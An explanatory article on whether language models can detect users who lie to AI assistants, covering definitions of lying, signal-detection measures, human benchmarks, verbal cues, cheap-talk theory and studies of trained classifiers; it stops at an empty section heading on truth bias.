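# Whether language models can detect lying users better than chance

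## Lying users, chance accuracy and the human benchmark

Lie detection means telling deliberate falsehoods from honest statements. Psychologists have studied how well people do it since at least the 1940s, usually by having volunteers watch, hear or read short statements and say which are lies. AI assistants now face a similar task. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to interpret and write language from very large amounts of text. They answer medical questions, handle complaints and draft letters for people they know almost nothing about. The right answer often depends on what those people report about themselves, and some of them lie. The question is whether a language model can identify the liars more often than someone guessing would.

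A woman who works in a clothes shop tells an AI assistant that she is a nurse and asks how much of a sedative a patient can safely take. A man who cracked the hinge of his headphones by sitting on them tells a retailer's AI assistant that they arrived that way and asks for a refund. A tenant asks for a letter reminding his landlord that the law requires landlords to repaint every five years. No such law applies to him, but he believes it does because a neighbour told him so.

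### What counts as a lie

The shop worker and the headphones man are lying, but the tenant is mistaken. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they tell someone else something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to actually be false. If the headphones man had never opened the box and had made up the cracked hinge, he would be lying even if the hinge turned out to be cracked.

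Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, base their research on the distinction between deception and factual error. Someone who thinks the Sun circles the Earth but writes the opposite to look informed is being deceptive, even though the sentence is correct. A system that only checks claims against facts will therefore flag honest mistakes and miss lies that happen to be true. Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models do tend to treat factual correctness as a sign of honesty.

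The traditional definition of lying requires an addressee whom the speaker takes to be a person, so on a strict reading nobody can lie to a robot. It does allow for lies that pass through a machine to the people behind it. A customer who types false answers into a cash machine, for example, lies to the bank. The headphones man is in the same position, since the retailer bears the loss. The shop worker's case is less clear, because perhaps no human being will ever read her message. This difference doesn't matter for detection, because she still writes what she believes is false and wants the system to act on it, and the model has the same words to work with either way. Here, a lying user is a person who tells an AI system something they believe is false in order to be believed.

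People can also mislead without lying. A hospital cleaner who writes that she has "worked on a ward for six years", hoping the assistant will take her for a nurse, has told the truth. Philosophers call this paltering. Withholding information isn't lying either, on the traditional definition. Psychologists often define lying more broadly. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* lists four types of lie: outright lies, exaggerations, embedded lies and omissions. Omissions are especially hard to detect from text alone, because every sentence may be true.

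Embedded lies, which are false elements in an otherwise true account, matter more for assistants. The man with the headphones did buy them on the date he gives, and the hinge is cracked, but he invented the cause. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, measured how much of such accounts is true. They asked 1,042 people to write truthfully about something that had happened to them, such as a car accident or a hospital stay, and also to write a version with lies that would gain them something, such as a larger insurance payment. The writers then marked which parts of the second version were false. About two thirds of a typical deceptive account was true, and the false third came largely from the writers' own past experiences. The exact proportion depends partly on the instructions, which told people to alter the real event and not to invent a new one. Still, judging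 a whole message as either a lie or the truth is often too coarse.

### What "better than chance" means

To score a lie detector, researchers need to know independently which statements are lies. Because lying depends on what the speaker believes, they usually tell participants when to lie or ask them what they really think. They can then count how many truths a judge believes and how many lies the judge catches. Accuracy is the share of all statements that the judge sorts correctly.

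Accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are in fact lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives the relation that he and Hee Sun Park worked out:

accuracy = (share of truths × rate of believing truths) + (share of lies × rate of catching lies)

Chance is the accuracy that guessing would produce. It is 50% when lies and truths are equally common, which is why most laboratory studies use equal numbers of each. If only 5 in 100 statements are lies, a judge who believes everyone scores 95% without detecting any lies.

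Even with equal numbers, one accuracy figure can describe very different judges. Suppose three judges each read 100 lies and 100 truths.

| Judge | Truths believed | Lies caught | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 95 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 55% | 0.61 |
| Doubter | 15 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 55% | 0.61 |
| Balanced judge | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 55% | 0.25 |

The believer and the doubter each sort 110 of the 200 statements correctly. The believer has a strong truth bias, a tendency to answer "truth" whatever the statement, and gives that answer 180 times. The doubter has an equally strong lie bias. As a result, the believer wrongly suspects 5 honest people and the doubter 85. Treating an honest user as a liar is called false suspicion, and a detector's accuracy alone doesn't show how often this happens.

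The last column measures discrimination, which is how well a judge separates lies from truths, regardless of any leaning toward one answer. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which models decisions on uncertain evidence. In this model, every statement seems suspicious to the judge to some degree. Lies seem a little more suspicious on average, but the bell-shaped distributions for lies and truths overlap. The judge picks a threshold and calls everything above it a lie. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. It equals the z-value of the share of lies that the judge calls lies minus the z-value of the share of truths that the judge calls lies, where a z-value is a share's position on the standard bell curve. For the believer, this is z(0.15) − z(0.05), or −1.036 + 1.645 = 0.61. The doubter's figures give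 the same result, so the two differ only in where they put the threshold. The balanced judge has the same accuracy as both, but a d′ less than half as large.

Accuracy can also differ when discrimination does not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from memory research, in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. Another says "old" far more readily, to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0.

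This calculation assumes that the two distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide. Many automated detectors score each statement instead of only giving a verdict, so their performance can be measured without that assumption. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, a study of how well people tell verified from unverified conspiracies, prefers AUC to d′ for this reason. If the assumption does hold, the believer and the doubter have an AUC of about 0.67 and the balanced judge has one of 0.57. AUC covers every possible threshold, so it does not show how a detector will behave at a particular one. A company can still set the threshold of a detector with a respectable AUC so low that it accuses most honest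 customers.

The strength of the evidence that a score is better than chance also depends on how many statements were judged. A person tossing a coin over 200 statements would get at least 110 right about 9% of the time, so a single score of 55% on that many is weak evidence. The same score over 2,000 statements would be very unlikely to come from luck alone, though accuracy would still be only 55%. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, which reanalyses 32,776 judgements from fourteen experiments, finds that human performance is poor in absolute terms yet statistically well above chance.

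### How well people do

The usual human benchmark comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pools data from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges assessed strangers in real time, without special training or aids such as the polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each 52 seconds long and from a different speaker. For 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half the messages were lies.

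The judges were right 54% of the time on average, correctly believing 61% of the truths and catching 47% of the lies. The average d′ was 0.24, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57 under the bell-curve assumption. They discriminated almost exactly as well as the balanced judge, but with a mild truth bias. Results also varied little. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that spread came from small samples, and Bond and DePaulo estimated the real standard deviation between studies at only 4.5 percentage points. Studies differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and groups that caught more lies tended to believe fewer truths.

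One of their comparisons is directly relevant to software that reads text. Judges who had only a written transcript did better than judges who had only silent video, and not significantly worse than judges who could hear the speaker, or both see and hear them. Not seeing or hearing the speaker may therefore hinder lie detection less than intuition suggests. However, these were transcripts of people talking, often at some length, and a typed request to a chatbot provides less evidence.

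Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people lean towards belief, even in an experiment about lying. In ordinary conversation, he argues, people believe statements without considering whether they are honest, until something prompts them to, such as an apparent motive to deceive or a researcher's questionnaire. Most communication is honest and checking all of it would be unbearable, so the habit is useful on balance, even though it means people are occasionally deceived. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) gives an example from psychology experiments. Researchers often plant an assistant among the participants to pose as one of them, and the real participants almost never suspect it. Their accuracy at catching that lie, he writes, "is near zero, not 54%". The familiar 54% benchmark thus describes people who have just been asked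 to look for lies, which weakens their truth bias but does not remove it.

People asked to judge whether someone is lying do only slightly better than chance. Levine attributes most of this small advantage to a few liars who give themselves away to nearly everyone. Most other people lie fairly well, and how honest a person seems has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

Bond and DePaulo suggest another explanation for the truth bias, which is that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because doing so implies that the speaker is a liar. The adaptive lie detector account, a rival to truth-default theory, holds that people make the best use of whatever information they have. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street find that these two theories propose very different mechanisms but make many of the same predictions about behaviour, so the existence of a truth bias does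 not show which is right. All of these explanations concern humans, and a language model could show the same bias for quite different reasons, or show the opposite bias.

People also have better ways to detect lies than laboratory studies usually allow. According to Levine, people discover most everyday lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the story, and they do much better than 54% when they can check facts and consider motives. The equivalent for an assistant is external verification, which uses evidence about a user from outside the conversation, such as a nursing register or a courier's photograph of a parcel.

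### How an assistant's position differs

Volunteers in a deception experiment know that some of the speakers are lying, and their only task is to identify them. An AI assistant answering a shop worker's question about sedatives has not been asked to judge whether she is lying. Asking a model "is this a lie?" therefore doesn't test whether it would detect the lie without being prompted.

The assistant also has less evidence. Fifty-two seconds of speech contains well over a hundred words, while a claim like "I'm a nurse" contains three. So short a claim leaves hardly any room for verbal cues, which are features of wording, such as the amount of detail, that differ on average between lies and truths. The assistant may have no record of the user, and so lack the modest advantage that familiarity gives human judges. In 21 experimental comparisons that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges who had already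 seen or heard the speaker averaged 55.9% accuracy, against 52.3% for those who had not.

Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, point out that volunteers who judge a series of statements gradually learn how long and detailed the accounts in that series usually are. A police investigator usually has only one statement and nothing to compare it with. The same problem applies to detecting lying users, so scores from experiments with many statements per judge may overstate how well the same method would work on one message from one user.

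Users who lie to an assistant also differ from liars in laboratory studies. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reviews the standard complaints about laboratory lies: the experimenter orders and approves them, the liar has little to gain or lose, and liar and judge rarely talk to each other. The headphones man chose to lie and stands to get his money back, but that does not necessarily make him easier to catch. The paper cites an experiment in which judges did equally well with lies that the experimenter had approved and lies that he had not, and it points out that most everyday lies are minor. The proportion of people who lie may be different, however. An article from the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes an experiment in which people tossed a coin and earned more by reporting more heads; cheating was three times as common when they reported to a machine as when they reported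 to a human. Reporting coin tosses for money is quite different from talking to an assistant, but the result is a reason not to rely on base rates from conversations between people.

Finally, a user whom the assistant refuses can try again, whereas in the typical experiment each liar gets one attempt at each judge. The shop worker can open a new conversation and claim to be a doctor, or a nurse, and mention a ward and a patient's weight. Suppose an assistant caught lies at the human rate of 47%, and its verdicts on separate attempts were independent. It would catch a liar on all three of their attempts only about one time in ten, so about nine liars in ten would get through at least once. Verdicts on the same lie in different words would probably be similar, which would lower that figure. A liar who worked out from each refusal what to change would raise it.

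## Why a lie might or might not show in text

An assistant that has only a user's words can catch a lie only if liars write differently from honest people. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why they might. Most concern accounts of events, where a liar has to invent what an honest person can remember. For example, a traveller who tells an insurer's assistant that a thief took her suitcase at a railway station has to invent the details if the theft never happened.

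### How lying could change what people write

According to cognitive load theory, a liar has to make up a story, keep it consistent with what they have already said and check that it sounds credible. That leaves less attention for the wording, so false accounts should be shorter and simpler. Velutharambath and colleagues, who review these theories, list more specific predictions. Liars should use more plain verbs of motion, such as "went", and fewer words that draw a contrast, such as "except" and "without". A lying traveller might write, "I went to the station, put my suitcase down and someone took it," while an honest one could more easily add that the suitcase held everything except her passport. But the effect is stronger in speech than in writing, and someone typing to an assistant can usually stop to think.

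Reality monitoring theory comes from research on how people tell memories of real events from imagined ones. Real memories contain more information about sights, sounds, places and times, so honest accounts should too: "It was on my left, by the ticket machine, and the floor was still wet." This prediction suits complete inventions better than embedded lies. Loconte and Kleinberg found that liars took much of their false material from their own past. A traveller whose suitcase was stolen two years ago in another city can use the details of that theft in a false report.

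According to the verifiability approach, liars know that detailed accounts are more believable but also that someone might check the details, so they should prefer details that nobody can check. Brennen and Magnussen give the example of a burglary suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen, which is harder to check than a claim to have been on the number 25 bus. The meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars, but found no evidence that liars give more uncheckable ones.

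Truth-tellers also tend to give more details of every kind. But some people are more talkative than others, and some events offer more to describe, so no particular number of details marks a lie. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines three other features. Complications are occurrences that make a story less straightforward ("I went to the wrong lost-property office first, because the station has two"). Liars should mention fewer of them, because inventing them takes imagination and liars like to keep their stories simple. Liars should offer more common knowledge details, which anyone could supply ("The station was full of commuters"), and more self-handicapping strategies, which are excuses for having little to say ("It happened so fast that there's nothing to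 describe").

According to *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, the theory of psychological distancing holds that liars cope with the unpleasant feelings that lying causes by keeping themselves out of the story, so they use "I" and "me" less and refer to other people more, as in "Someone took the suitcase while people were boarding." But Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns, while liars from collectivistic cultures used more.

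### How weak single cues are

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003), the standard survey of cues, is a meta-analysis of 1,338 estimates for 158 possible verbal and nonverbal signs of lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth-tellers and told less compelling stories, but many of the cues had little or no connection with lying. Among the 88 cues with at least three independent estimates, the median effect size (d) was 0.10, which means that the averages for lies and truths differed by a tenth of a standard deviation.

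Later meta-analyses focused on words. *A Meta-Analysis of Linguistic Cues to Deception* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies that used software to count 79 cues. Several theories received some support. Liars distanced themselves more from events and used fewer words about what they saw, heard or felt. Hauch's 2015 dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, which contains the same analysis, reports that truth-tellers used slightly more words expressing uncertainty, although researchers often list hedges such as "maybe" as signs of lying. The average effect was small.

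Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, give figures for two kinds of single cue. For word counts made with dictionary software, which tallies words in categories such as emotion or time, the effect size is g = 0.26. For verifiable details it is g = 0.49. (Hedges' g is d with a small correction for sample size.) They convert these figures into accuracy with a formula:

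accuracy = Φ(g/2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Like d′, the formula assumes equally wide bell curves for lies and truths, here with averages g standard deviations apart. It also assumes that lies and truths are equally common. The best threshold is then halfway between the averages, g/2 from each, and it correctly classifies a share Φ(g/2) of the truths and the same share of the lies. This gives Φ(0.13), or 55.2%, for word counts and Φ(0.245), or 59.7%, for verifiable details. The same formula converts the other effect sizes, ignoring their direction.

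| Cue | Effect size | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median cue in DePaulo and colleagues | 0.10 | 52.0% |
| Word counts by dictionary software | 0.26 | 55.2% |
| Total details (Vrij and colleagues) | 0.28 to 0.45 | 55.6% to 58.9% |
| Common knowledge details (Vrij and colleagues) | 0.40 to 0.46 | 57.9% to 59.1% |
| Verifiable details | 0.49 | 59.7% |
| Complications (Vrij and colleagues) | 0.51 to 0.62 | 60.1% to 62.2% |

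A typical word count is about as useful as an unaided human judge, and complications are somewhat more useful. Reaching 90% accuracy would require an effect size of about 2.6.

Even these modest figures are probably too high for an assistant. They hold only if the detector knows the best threshold, which it cannot learn from a single message. Vrij and colleagues analysed only their own group's studies, all of spoken statements, so the results for complications may not apply to typed messages. The estimate for verifiable details is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.74, equivalent to an accuracy of 55% to 64%. A separate meta-analysis by Palena, Caso and colleagues, *The Verifiability Approach*, put the effect at 0.42, or 58.3% accuracy.

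The published effects may also be inflated. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to show how small studies and journals' preference for positive results could make weak cues look strong. According to Brennen and Magnussen, if there is even slight publication bias, the published results look much as they would if people could not use any cue to spot a lie. The evidence was weaker for cues that researchers had studied more often. Individual cues have also failed to replicate. One study asked questions about plans to a group of people, some of whom lied. When *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* repeated it, specific references to time did not reliably separate liars from truth-tellers (d = −0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.30).

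Velutharambath and colleagues report perhaps the most discouraging result. They collected arguments in German and English, labelled each by whether its writer believed it, and found almost no correlation between the usual cues and deception. In other English datasets, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but the useful ones varied by dataset. The arguments they collected were about factual claims, so theories about memory hardly applied. The same is true when users lie to assistants about beliefs and intentions, since there is no event to remember.

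### The limit on any detector

A better detector might find patterns that no psychologist has thought of, but the limit on its accuracy would still depend only on how differently liars and honest people write.

For every possible message x, let p(x) be the probability that an honest person writes it and q(x) the probability that a liar does. If lies and truths are equally common, the best policy is to answer "lie" whenever q(x) is larger than p(x), and "truth" otherwise. This policy is right with probability ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)), where Σ means the sum over all possible messages. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and p and q each add up to 1, so the expression simplifies to:

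best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV

TV is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. It is 0 if liars and honest people write every message equally often and 1 if they never write the same message. For two equally wide bell curves, the accuracy limit equals Φ(g/2).

Suppose a detector checks only whether an account contains a complication, and that 60% of truths and 45% of lies contain one. The total variation distance is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, so if truths and lies are equally common, the detector can be right at most 57.5% of the time. It reaches that figure by classifying every account with a complication as true and every other account as a lie. It then classifies 60% of truths and 55% of lies correctly, but wrongly labels 40% of honest people as liars.

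Additional cues can raise the limit, though slowly. Suppose each additional cue also appears in 60% of truths and 45% of lies, and that the cues are independent among liars and among truth-tellers. The highest possible accuracy is then 57.9% with two cues, 61.1% with three and 68.6% with ten. Real cues overlap because longer accounts tend to contain more of all of them, so ten real cues would raise accuracy less. Loconte and colleagues cite a theoretical maximum of about 68% for combined cues.

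If lies are rare, a weak cue may not justify any accusations. If only 5% of accounts are false, an account without a complication has just under a 7% chance of being a lie, so a detector designed for the highest accuracy should still classify it as true.

The limit is especially severe for short claims. If nurses and people pretending to be nurses are equally likely to write "I am a nurse" and nothing else, the total variation distance is 0 and the best possible accuracy is 50%. Even a more capable model couldn't do better without more text, such as the rest of the conversation or the answer to a question, or evidence from outside the conversation.

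### Why free claims carry little information

Economists have a reason to expect liars and honest people to use the same words. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what later became known as cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty for the sender and that the recipient cannot check. One party knows something the other needs for a decision, but the two want somewhat different decisions. Crawford and Sobel proved that the further apart their interests are, the less precise any believable message can be.

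Suppose, in the headphones case, that a customer's headphones may have lost anything from 0% to 100% of their value, with every figure equally likely. The retailer wants to refund exactly the loss, while customers want ten percentage points more. Both sides mind large departures from their preferred refund much more than small ones. If the retailer believed exact figures, customers would add ten points to theirs, so the retailer cannot keep believing them. In this model, at most two distinct messages can be believable. Customers who have lost less than 30% say the damage is slight and receive 15%, and the rest say it is serious and receive 65%. A customer who has lost exactly 30% would like 40%, which is equally far from both refunds, so nobody gains by switching messages. If customers want 25 points or more above their loss, no message is informative, so the retailer should ignore what they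 say.

The conflict over the sedative is simpler because the shop worker wants the dose whether or not she is a nurse. If an assistant gives it to anyone who claims to be a nurse, everyone who wants the dose has a reason to say so, and the assistant learns almost nothing from the claim.

Users' claims can still be informative when users have no reason to mislead the assistant, even if it can't check them. Someone who asks for a recipe and mentions a nut allergy wants the assistant to know the truth, and would gain nothing by inventing the allergy. An assistant can therefore learn more by considering what the user would gain from a false claim than by studying how they worded it.

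When interests conflict, a signal can still be informative if it is harder for liars to send than for honest people. Michael Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973): employers can learn something about ability from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, if abler people find it easier to earn. Asking users for more evidence is not enough by itself. The headphones man can photograph his cracked hinge as easily as a customer whose pair arrived broken. A nursing registration number is a better signal if the assistant checks it, because a nurse already has one and the shop worker would have to find or steal one rather than make one up.

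Similarly, giving verifiable details, such as a kiosk and a time, is risky for a liar only if someone might check them. Palena and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on whether interviewees were told that the investigator might check what they said (an "information protocol"). A lying user who assumes that a chatbot checks nothing has less reason to leave such details out.

### Imperfect imitation

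The cheap-talk argument assumes that liars know exactly what an honest person would write and can write it themselves. To copy honest accounts, they would need to know how often such accounts include complications, gaps in memory or the name of a kiosk, and few people know this. Liars have to guess, and some of their guesses are wrong. According to Vrij and colleagues, liars think that admitting to a poor memory looks suspicious, and they keep their stories simple even though honest stories are often untidy. These mistakes keep the total variation distance above zero.

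Motivation may make lies harder to detect in text. The verifiability meta-analysis found a smaller difference between liars and truth-tellers when participants had an incentive to appear credible. Most people who lie to get something from an assistant have that incentive. Liars who deliberately imitate truth-tellers could reduce the difference further.

Imperfect imitation also helps a detector more when the liar has to write more. A liar has many chances to make a mistake in a false account of a theft, but hardly any in "I am a nurse." Suppose, however, that one in ten people who falsely claim to be nurses adds something no nurse would write, while the other nine write exactly what nurses do. The total variation distance is then 0.1 and the best possible accuracy is 55%. This is close to the human average, which Levine explains in much the same way. A detector that relied only on these additions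 would miss nine liars in ten but would never flag a real nurse.

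## Classifiers trained on labelled lies

A trained classifier is a model that researchers have fitted to statements labelled as lies or truths so that it can sort new ones. It estimates from these examples where liars and honest people differ, because nobody knows exactly how often each group sends each possible message. There are thousands of these classifiers, and on average they score far better than people. Researchers disagree about whether they score well because they recognise lies or because they recognise how the lies were collected.

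### How researchers build and test a classifier

These classifiers are trained on statements labelled as lies or truths. Most often, researchers tell volunteers whether to lie and trust them to comply. Some use tasks that let them check every statement, such as describing an object or taking part in a staged theft. Others infer the labels, for instance from court verdicts, and any mistake by the court then becomes a mistake in the data.

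A classifier works on numbers, so researchers convert each text into a list of them. The simplest lists record how often each word occurs, or how many words dictionary software counts in each category. An embedding is a list that a neural network produces, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Next, the researchers fit a model to the lists and labels. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives every feature a weight and turns the total into a probability:

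probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts b and the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Suppose a model for luggage claims has a b of 0 and gives "went" a weight of 0.3, "someone" 0.4, "except" −0.8 and every other word 0. For "I went to the station, put my suitcase down and someone took it", s is 0.7 and the probability of a lie is 67%. If the traveller adds that the case held everything except her passport, s falls to −0.1 and the probability to 48%.

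Fine-tuning, a newer method, trains a language model further on the labelled statements after it has learned from a large body of text. The model is usually a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's AI assistants. Unlike methods based on word counts, it can use word order and context.

A model with enough weights can memorise its training statements, so researchers test it on others. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has served as the test. Because all ten parts come from the same collection, if its honest and false statements differ for some reason unrelated to lying, the difference will also help the classifier in the test. A separately gathered collection gives a harder test, but only 24% of the classifiers that Loconte and colleagues reviewed had been tested on one.

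### Average accuracy over 25 years

That review covers 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers. Loconte and colleagues could pool results for 3,653 of the classifiers, tested on 97 datasets. With equal numbers of lies and truths, average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), 20 percentage points above the human benchmark. Under the bell-curve formula for single cues, this accuracy corresponds to an effect size of about 1.3, more than twice that of complications.

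The advantage disappears when one label is much more common than the other. In datasets where 90% of statements had the same label, the predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would get by always choosing the more common label. Most users of an assistant are presumably honest, so unbalanced datasets are the more realistic case.

The review also estimates how accuracy changes with one choice when the others stay the same.

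| Choice | Compared with | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers told to lie, statements not checkable | Checkable statements | +5.7 |
| Labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as verdicts | Checkable statements | −5.2 |
| Online experiment | Offline experiment | +18.5 |
| Embeddings | Word categories and similar features | +1.5 |
| Transformers, typically fine-tuned | Simple statistical models | +3.5 |
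| Large language models, mostly prompted | Simple statistical models | −1.2 |
| Test on a different dataset | Cross-validation within one dataset | −4.7 |

The source of the data makes the largest difference to accuracy. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies produce better classifiers because they supply more training examples. The median online experiment had 1,031 statements, compared with 277 for the median offline one. Offline experiments usually give researchers more control over who lies about what, but their predicted accuracy is only 62.0%, with a confidence interval (45% to 76%) that includes chance.

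The regression also predicted an accuracy of just 12.8% when researchers had inferred the labels from weak evidence, such as other people's impressions. That figure is implausible, because reversing such a classifier's answers would make it highly accurate. Nearly all of these labels came from material that researchers found online, and Loconte and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the source.

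More sophisticated models have improved accuracy surprisingly little. Classifiers using word frequencies had a predicted accuracy of 81.1%, slightly above the 79.5% for those using embeddings. The figure for large language models comes from 12 reports, and most of the researchers prompted the model for a verdict instead of training it on examples. The main literature search took place in March 2025, and a second search of six of the seven databases in January 2026 added work published in 2025. The review includes nothing from 2026, so it provides little evidence about the models that assistants run on now.

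Results also vary very widely around the average. After the analysis accounted for the choices in the table, 87% of the remaining variation came from differences between datasets. The choice of lies therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model, and most lies in this literature are unlike those of the headphones man. Fake reviews were the subject of 42% of the reports. Only five reports dealt mainly with embedded lies, and 19 with identity and personal information, the category closest to the shop worker's claim to be a nurse.

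### How a dataset can produce false success

In 2011 Myle Ott and three colleagues released a collection of real and fake hotel reviews. Together with a 2013 follow-up, it became the most reused dataset in the field, appearing in 74 of the 289 reports. The real reviews came from the travel website TripAdvisor, and the fake ones came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Loconte and colleagues point out that this difference in origin may have inflated the scores of classifiers trained on the reviews.

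People who review a hotel on a travel website differ from people doing a paid writing task in more than honesty. They chose to write, may follow the website's conventions, and have their own reasons for praising or criticising the hotel. A classifier can use any of these differences. Its best possible accuracy depends on the total variation distance between the two sets of texts, which reflects all of them. High accuracy therefore shows that the sets differ, but not that lying caused the difference.

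Suppose the headphones retailer wants to catch false refund claims. It takes 1,000 honest complaints from its website and pays 1,000 people to invent others. The real customers quote order numbers, make typing errors and mention earlier emails, while the paid writers produce neat paragraphs about an imaginary product. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using these differences. But the headphones man is a customer with a real order number, and he types as carelessly as anyone else, so the classifier would probably classify his claim as honest.

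### Kinds of lie the classifier has not seen

Even without such a flaw, a classifier may learn only one kind of lie. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* describes an early experiment, from 2023, with FLAN-T5, a Google language model that is tiny by present standards. The researchers used 2,500 opinions on topics such as abortion, 5,506 accounts of personal memories and 1,640 descriptions of plans for the coming week. About half of each set was false. They put each person's opinions in either the training data or the test data, never both, because the model might otherwise have learned individual writing styles.

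They first trained and tested FLAN-T5 on the same kind of statement, then trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of the two FLAN-T5 versions they used, and of logistic regression on word counts.

| Statements in the test | Word counts, trained on the same kind | FLAN-T5, trained on the same kind | FLAN-T5, trained on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
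| Opinions | 76.2% | 82.6% | 49.4% |
| Memories | 57.6% | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Plans | 67.1% | 71.5% | 55.7% |

The results for the memories in the last column are slightly better than chance, though the paper describes the column as chance level. Random guessing on 5,506 items would almost never reach 54.2% accuracy, and the smaller version of FLAN-T5 reached 55.4%. A little of what the model learned may carry over, about enough to match a human judge, but for practical purposes it lost nearly all of its advantage.

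This may be because the cues to lying differed between opinions, memories and plans. Honest opinions were longer than false ones on average (67 words against 51), as were honest memories (270 against 241), but honest descriptions of plans were shorter (47 against 54). A model that has learned from opinions and memories that longer texts are more honest will therefore tend to rate false plans as more honest than true ones. Concrete words were more common in honest plans and in false opinions, and liars referred to themselves less in opinions but more in memories and plans.

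FLAN-T5 was right 79.3% of the time when trained on all three kinds of lie together. One model can therefore detect several kinds of lie, provided it is trained on examples of each. A retailer that had verified thousands of its refund claims might build a useful classifier for refunds, but it could not expect that classifier to recognise people pretending to be nurses.

These losses of 16 to 33 points are far larger than the average of 4.7 in the review by Loconte and colleagues. The review counts any separate dataset as different, even if it contains the same kind of lie. A classifier trained on one set of fake reviews and tested on another has a much easier task than FLAN-T5 had.

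### Separating belief from fact

Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that much of the field's success came from accidents in how the data was collected. They tested this on DEFABEL, their three sets of German and English arguments, labelled by whether the writer believed what they argued. To choose claims for the arguments, they took 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and asked volunteers what they believed. They kept the 30 questions that divided the volunteers most, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps.

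For the earlier German set, the researchers told each participant which statement to defend and afterwards asked whether the participant believed it. This produced 1,031 texts, 62% of them deceptive. People who have just argued for something may start to believe it, so the researchers may have labelled some lies as honest.

They reversed the order for a later German set of 968 texts and an English set of 804. Participants read ten statements, chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. Each then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments (everyone received it) and said the texts would appear in a public forum. Half of the texts in these two sets are lies, and each lie is paired with a truth by the same person on the same topic.

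The researchers trained four classifiers on word categories, readability scores and similar features, and also fine-tuned a transformer. They did the same with four older English datasets, including the opinions and plans from the FLAN-T5 experiment. The table shows accuracy on held-out texts, whose topics were not supposed to appear in the training data.

| Dataset | Texts in the test | Four feature-based classifiers | Fine-tuned transformer |
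|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, also used with FLAN-T5 | 500 | 71% to 74% | 78% |
| Opinions, cross-cultural collection | 400 | 57% to 66% | 62% |
| Plans, also used with FLAN-T5 | 328 | 62% to 63% | 70% |
| Short factual statements on any topic | 1,434 | 58% | 72% |
| DEFABEL, English | 150 | 47% to 53% | 53% |
| DEFABEL, later German set | 192 | 46% to 53% | 55% |
| DEFABEL, earlier German set | 203 | 52% to 58% | 57% |

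The transformer scored 57% on the earlier German set only because it called every text a lie and 57% of them were. The other DEFABEL scores are close to 50%. With only 150 English texts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the true accuracy could be close to the human 54% but is very unlikely to be 70%. Cross-validation on the larger English training set gave similar scores, from 48% to 52%.

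Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, correctly classified 71% of the short factual statements without any training on lies, almost as many as the fine-tuned transformer. Many of those lies may have been detectable because they contradicted well-known facts.

### Truth bias and the models' reasons

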